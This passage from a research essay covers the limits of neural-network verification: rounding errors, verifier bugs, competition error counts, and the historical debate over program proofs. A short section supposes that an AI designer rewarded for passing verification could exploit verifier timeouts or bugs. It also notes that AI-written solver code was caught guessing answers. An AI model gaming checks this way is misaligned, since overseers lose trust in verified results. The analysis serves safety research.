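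Certified training still lowers standard accuracy considerably. Konstantin Kaulen trained his classifiers with MTL-IBP, and those for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 stayed below 58% standard accuracy, while ordinary training can produce classifiers above 95% on the same dataset. A developer who competes on standard accuracy alone therefore has a reason not to use certified training, unless users reject networks they cannot verify.

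### Proofs about real numbers

Most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round the result of each operation. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function that some networks use as a cheaper substitute for S-shaped sigmoid functions:

s(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, s(x) never falls as x rises. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, s(15) is 0.9375 but s(15.00000286) is 0.93749994. The computer cannot represent 16.00000286 exactly, so after adding 1 it rounds the denominator up to 16.00000381, which makes the quotient slightly too small. A proof that s never decreases in exact arithmetic therefore does not hold for the program.

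Such errors also depend on the order of operations, which varies between processors and libraries. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), a message from the competition's organisers, describes inputs that were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored that year's results twice, with and without a small tolerance. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the only difference in the rankings was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

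A tolerance can make contradictory answers count as correct. Suppose the property is that an output stays below 2, and its true maximum is 1.99995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could submit the input that gives 1.99995 as a counterexample even though another had correctly proved the property. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property even without the tolerance, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result does not count against others. These rules make borderline decisions reproducible, but the network may still behave differently on the machine where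 it is deployed.

A verifier can account for rounding, and PyRAT's developers claim that their tool does so soundly when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another option is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% and wrong answers for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

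Other researchers have demonstrated that rounding errors can invalidate proofs from existing network verifiers.

### Verifier bugs under selection

Even a small rate of false proofs can matter if most candidates are unsafe. Suppose a verifier certifies every safe design and wrongly certifies one in 10,000 unsafe ones. If only 100 out of a million designs are safe, it certifies those 100 and about 100 unsafe ones. Half of the certified designs are then unsafe, even though the developer rejects every design on which the verifier times out. If 90% of the designs were safe, the same verifier would certify about 10 unsafe designs and 900,000 safe ones.

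The competition's error counts do not measure this rate, because they combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer attributes part of the tool's poor performance to a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. Under a rejection rule, such a bug could make the user reject a safe design but would not make them accept an unsafe one.

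All 16 recorded errors of α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple occurred on the SAT ReLU benchmark and SoundnessBench, which exist to test verifiers. These two benchmarks make up only 160 of the 3,373 regular instances. Their unusual networks may be more likely to trigger bugs. But more of their answers are also known in advance, so similar errors on other benchmarks could have gone unnoticed.

Training on a verifier's bounds could worsen the effects of a bug in the verifier. If the code that computes L_ver sometimes produced bounds that were too tight, gradient descent could lower the loss by moving the weights to where the error was larger. Checking the finished network with a different verifier would help only if the two verifiers did not share the bug. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, for instance, both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. An independent proof checker would be a better safeguard,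 because it is usually much simpler than a verifier and takes no part in the search.

### Selection by advanced AI systems

An advanced AI system that designs other systems could search far more candidates than human developers can. If its reward depended on passing verification, it might find designs that exploit the verifier's timeouts or bugs, whether or not it intended to. This is a conjecture, since the experiments above concern networks that people trained for a known purpose. No published study appears to test whether AI systems that design networks drift towards designs on which verifiers cannot reach a verdict.

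Experience with AI-written solvers suggests that the checks matter a great deal. SATLUTION's developers checked every answer, and they caught solver code that guessed its answers only because of those checks. Vibecheck, which a language model mostly wrote, had no recorded errors in the 2026 competition, which penalised false answers heavily, although the organisers could have missed false claims of safety.

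Researchers could test this directly on small networks by having an AI system improve two groups of classifiers over many rounds, accepting classifiers whose verification times out in one group and rejecting them in the other. If the share of timeouts rose only in the first group, the acceptance rule would be the likely cause. If it rose in both, optimizing for performance would probably be enough to make the networks harder to verify.

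## Past predictions about formal verification and the comparison with trained networks

Both critics and supporters of formal verification have made forecasts that turned out wrong, and at least one critic's forecast relied on a worst-case theorem. The best-known attack on the field is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). It argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would do this with a program proof, which they imagined as a 20,000-line printout for a 300-line program. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

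### Proofs of programs

Their more specific predictions were that

- nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough to do real work
- fully automatic verifiers were out of the question
- a proof of one program would not help with another, or even with the same program after a one-line change
- the step from what people want to a formal specification would always be informal

In 1979, critics of formal verification could point out that nobody had verified even one working system. That changed within a few years. *Program Verification*, a survey from the 1980s, describes a verified computer network interface of more than 4,200 lines of code. Two later landmarks are CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

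| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | about 10,000 lines | about 100,000 lines | 6 person-years |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines | about 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| Borrow checker for the language Move (2026) | not stated | 39,000 lines | 27 working days |

The CompCert figures come from the personal site andygauge, and the seL4 figures come from seL4's developers. The last row comes from Lean (2026), a presentation by the non-profit that develops the Lean proof assistant.

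Testing supports the CompCert proof. A reader's comment on *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) quotes the team behind Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to find compiler bugs. The team used about six CPU-years to test CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. The proof did not cover the whole compiler, and earlier tests had found bugs in the unverified parts.

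The prediction about automation held for much longer. People wrote the proofs of CompCert and seL4 in proof assistants, where the user supplies the argument and a small program, the kernel, checks every step. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, jokingly calls the dominant method "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students".

De Millo and colleagues expected automation to fail partly because of a worst-case bound. They cited Albert Meyer's observation that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. But a verifier only has to handle the formulas that real programs produce, which need not include the worst ones of that length.

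AI systems now write some proofs with little help. According to Lean's developers, a general-purpose AI autonomously converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, and the new code passed the library's test suite and was proved correct by the AI. In a project on the borrow checker, which enforces memory-safety rules, the AI model Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but a person had to find the new proof strategies. The researcher who led the project estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI. Because Lean's developers chose which successes to present, these examples don't show how often such attempts fail.

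The prediction that proofs would not carry over has mostly failed too. Programmers use theorems from Lean's mathematical library, which has more than 750 contributors. For example, SampCert generates the random noise that protects individuals' data in an Amazon service, and its 12,000-line proof relies on the library's Fourier analysis. Proofs are harder to carry over when the program itself changes. According to Lean's presentation, minor code edits often broke whole-program proofs that used the older solver Z3, but proofs of Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt now adapt when engineers rewrite the code for new hardware.

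De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read program verification proofs. People instead trust the proof checker's kernel, which is small enough to examine and which several groups have reimplemented independently. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* about their 1979 paper, Leslie Lamport judges that the paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions, and the later record supports him.

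### Proofs about physical machines

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, objected that one can prove theorems about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause physical machines to act. Fetzer concluded that verification as a generally applicable and completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

This is true if "completely reliable" is taken literally, but it doesn't make proofs useless. McCarthy's draft reply to both critiques, *The very idea of program verification* (1989), gives the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. It is a mathematical question whether the program clears an aeroplane to land only after receiving a signal that the runway is clear. But safe landings also depend on sensors, radios and pilots, so proving that the aeroplanes land safely requires a theory of how these behave.

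Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people did hold this view. McCarthy's draft describes the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on cases, although it also lists ways a verified program can fail, including faulty machines and wrong specifications.

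Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the developers of seL4 still test unverified configurations, timing, code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether the interface does what they intended. Fetzer's concern also applies to the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which used side effects of how processors execute instructions to read secret data. A proof based only on what each instruction is supposed to compute does not cover those effects.

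### Processors and the number of states

Early doubts about model checking concerned the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of memory bits. The first model checkers, in the early 1980s, visited states one by one, so it was reasonable to fear that the method would never handle more than small examples. The fear was justified for tools that work this way, but it was a poor forecast for hardware verification, because binary decision diagrams, SAT-based methods and IC3 reason about many states at once.

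Paulson (2025) recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* that hardware verification became a reality between 1985 and 1995, while software verification seemed stuck. Cost was one reason to start with chips, since a company can patch software but may have to replace a faulty chip. In 1994, an error in the Pentium processor's division circuit led Intel to write off $475 million. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that they had replaced coverage-driven testing with formal verification for the execution engine of the Core i7 processor.

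### Specifications and overconfident supporters

The prediction about specifications has held up best. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that real specifications are long and peculiar, and gave the example of the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. McCarthy rejected their conclusions but also considered specifications one of the two main obstacles to progress. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that AI will make verification mainstream and that defining the right specification will become the main challenge.

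The zlib proof illustrates the problem. One of its main theorems says, in simplified form, that for any data,

decompress(compress(data)) = data,

as long as the output limit is large enough. This is a useful guarantee, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The equation does not require compress to make anything smaller or to use the zlib format, and it does not cover corrupt files. Those requirements need other theorems or tests.

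Calling software "verified" can also give a false impression of how much a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its code as verified. The report comes from one party to a dispute, and Cryspen published a long response.

Supporters of formal verification also made forecasts that failed. In 1969 Tony Hoare looked forward to a time when programs, compilers and hardware would be proved correct, leaving the reliability of the electronics as the only limit on confidence. The designers of Euclid, a 1970s language, included no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. Euclid never came into wide use. In 1996 Hoare wrote, in a passage that Regehr quotes on his blog, that the problem of program correctness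 had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted".

McCarthy predicted in 1989 that many contracts for programs would one day require computer-aided verification of at least some specifications. He gave no date, so it may still come true. Leroy's *Milner award lecture* describes formal tools as a recent addition to the certification of aircraft software, which involves reviews, analysis and much testing. Lipton's 2019 post quotes Harry Lewis, who was editing a collection of classic papers, as saying that formal verification of large software systems was "still a rarity".

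### Whether the success carries over to networks

SAT solving and hardware verification succeeded despite worst-case hardness, so a worst-case theorem alone is a poor reason to predict that network verification will fail. Their success supports optimism about networks only if networks share whatever made circuits tractable.

Modular design may help explain why processors can be verified in practice despite worst-case hardness. Engineers build a processor from parts with specified functions, so they can verify a part such as the divider separately. Many parts are also small and repeated. An adder repeats a one-bit cell of about five gates, and one short statement about the carries covers every copy. A convolutional network also applies the same filter at many positions, but a single filter in VGG-16 can have 4,608 weights, and each layer has its own filters. Engineers also don't specify what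 properties each layer's output must have for the next layer.

Modularity and repetition are not enough to make a problem easy for solvers. The encryption standard AES has a highly structured circuit made of repeated rounds, yet *SAT Solvers* notes that solvers do not appear to break it. A reader of that post suggests instead that solvers succeed because programmers usually have a simple reason why their program is correct, and this reason splits into a few cases that a solver can find. AES fits this explanation because its designers had no short argument for what the secret key is and wanted none to exist.

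Training doesn't provide a comparable reason why a network works. It adjusts the weights until the errors on examples are small, and nobody has to understand the result. A short reason may still exist, as the no-coincidence conjecture suggests for certain circuits, but a verifier can't get it from the designer.

Specifications differ as well. For whole-number division of a by b, the quotient q and remainder r must satisfy

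a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

No precise formula defines which images show a stop sign. Local robustness has a precise definition, but a network can be robust around an image and still give the wrong answer for every input near that image.

Developers can make networks easier to verify by using certified training, which usually lowers standard accuracy, or by restricting the architecture. In an input-convex network, for example, the weights after the first layer are never negative, so the output is a convex function of the input. A single linear program can then check that the output never falls below a limit, because minimising the output pushes every relaxed ReLU down to its true value. It can still be hard to check that the output never exceeds a limit, and such networks can represent only convex functions.

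The difference in shared benchmarks may matter least in the long run, because more years of competition could close it even if trained networks remain unlike circuits. SAT researchers have held regular competitions for more than two decades, while the 2026 network verification competition was only the seventh.

### Arguments for optimism and scepticism

Optimists can point to rapid progress in verifiers, which now settle many of the ACAS Xu instances in seconds, and to the effects of certified training. Some also expect much from automated proof writing. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal methods as a way to oversee AI systems, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a machine checks the long, mechanical part.

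This division of labour works only if a manageable proof exists, and nobody knows how often trained networks have one. The successes in software verification involved programs designed to be understood. AI-written proofs could more directly help verify the ordinary code around a network, or help replace the network with a verified program where somebody can write a specification.

Even obvious proofs can take tools too long. Lean's presentation describes a program that reads b, sets a to b, and then repeats

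a := a + a
a := a − b

n times. Since 2b − b = b, a ends up equal to b. Yet the cost of verifying the program with Lean's standard proof-writing framework grew faster than n. A new framework made the growth linear up to n = 1,000. Engineering of this kind could help network verifiers too, but it does not remove a search that is itself exponential.

Some sceptics stress that no natural classes of networks are easy to verify. Limiting the number of inputs does not produce such a class, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem probably gets harder with depth. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons can have on the order of n^(hd) linear pieces. With 5 inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, that is about 10^30 pieces, too many to check one by one. Even approximating the maximum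 output within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

They also found that the fast method for checking whether two inputs ever give the same output works for networks with one hidden layer, but that under standard assumptions no comparable method exists for two. Optimists can reply that these are again worst-case results. Input-convex networks are also a partial exception, since Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for computing one measure of how sensitive these networks are to changes in the input.

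Dickson (2024) makes a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that even with complete rules for the natural sciences, it would be very difficult to get models and initial data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. He therefore urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. McCarthy's distinction narrows this objection. A developer can prove, without modelling the world, that a controller never sends a command above a limit. Proving that the command never hurts anyone does require a model of the world, and a faster verifier would not make that model more accurate.

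*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools, and that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to computers that round. The claim about rounding is too strong, because a proof with a margin larger than the total rounding error still holds for the actual program. The claim about size is fair for broad properties, but narrow properties of large networks such as VGG-16 can be easy to prove.

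### Results that would favour each side

The most informative measurement would track the size of the networks that verifiers can handle at a fixed accuracy and for a fixed property. Konstantin Kaulen's wider CIFAR-10 classifier, with 14% timeouts at a radius of 2/255, is a baseline. If verifiers timed out less often on networks ten times as wide, with the same accuracy, radius and time limit and with unfiltered images, that would be strong evidence for the optimists. Progress that depended on lower accuracy, a smaller radius or fewer varying pixels would favour the sceptics.

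Reusable proofs would also strengthen the comparison with hardware. Researchers could retrain a network on slightly different data and measure how much of the old case tree remains valid. They could also look for properties of individual layers that combine into a proof about the whole network, as the specifications of a processor's parts combine into a proof about the processor. A theorem showing that ordinary training on realistic data usually produces networks without short robustness proofs would support the sceptics far more than another hardness proof that relies on specially chosen weights.
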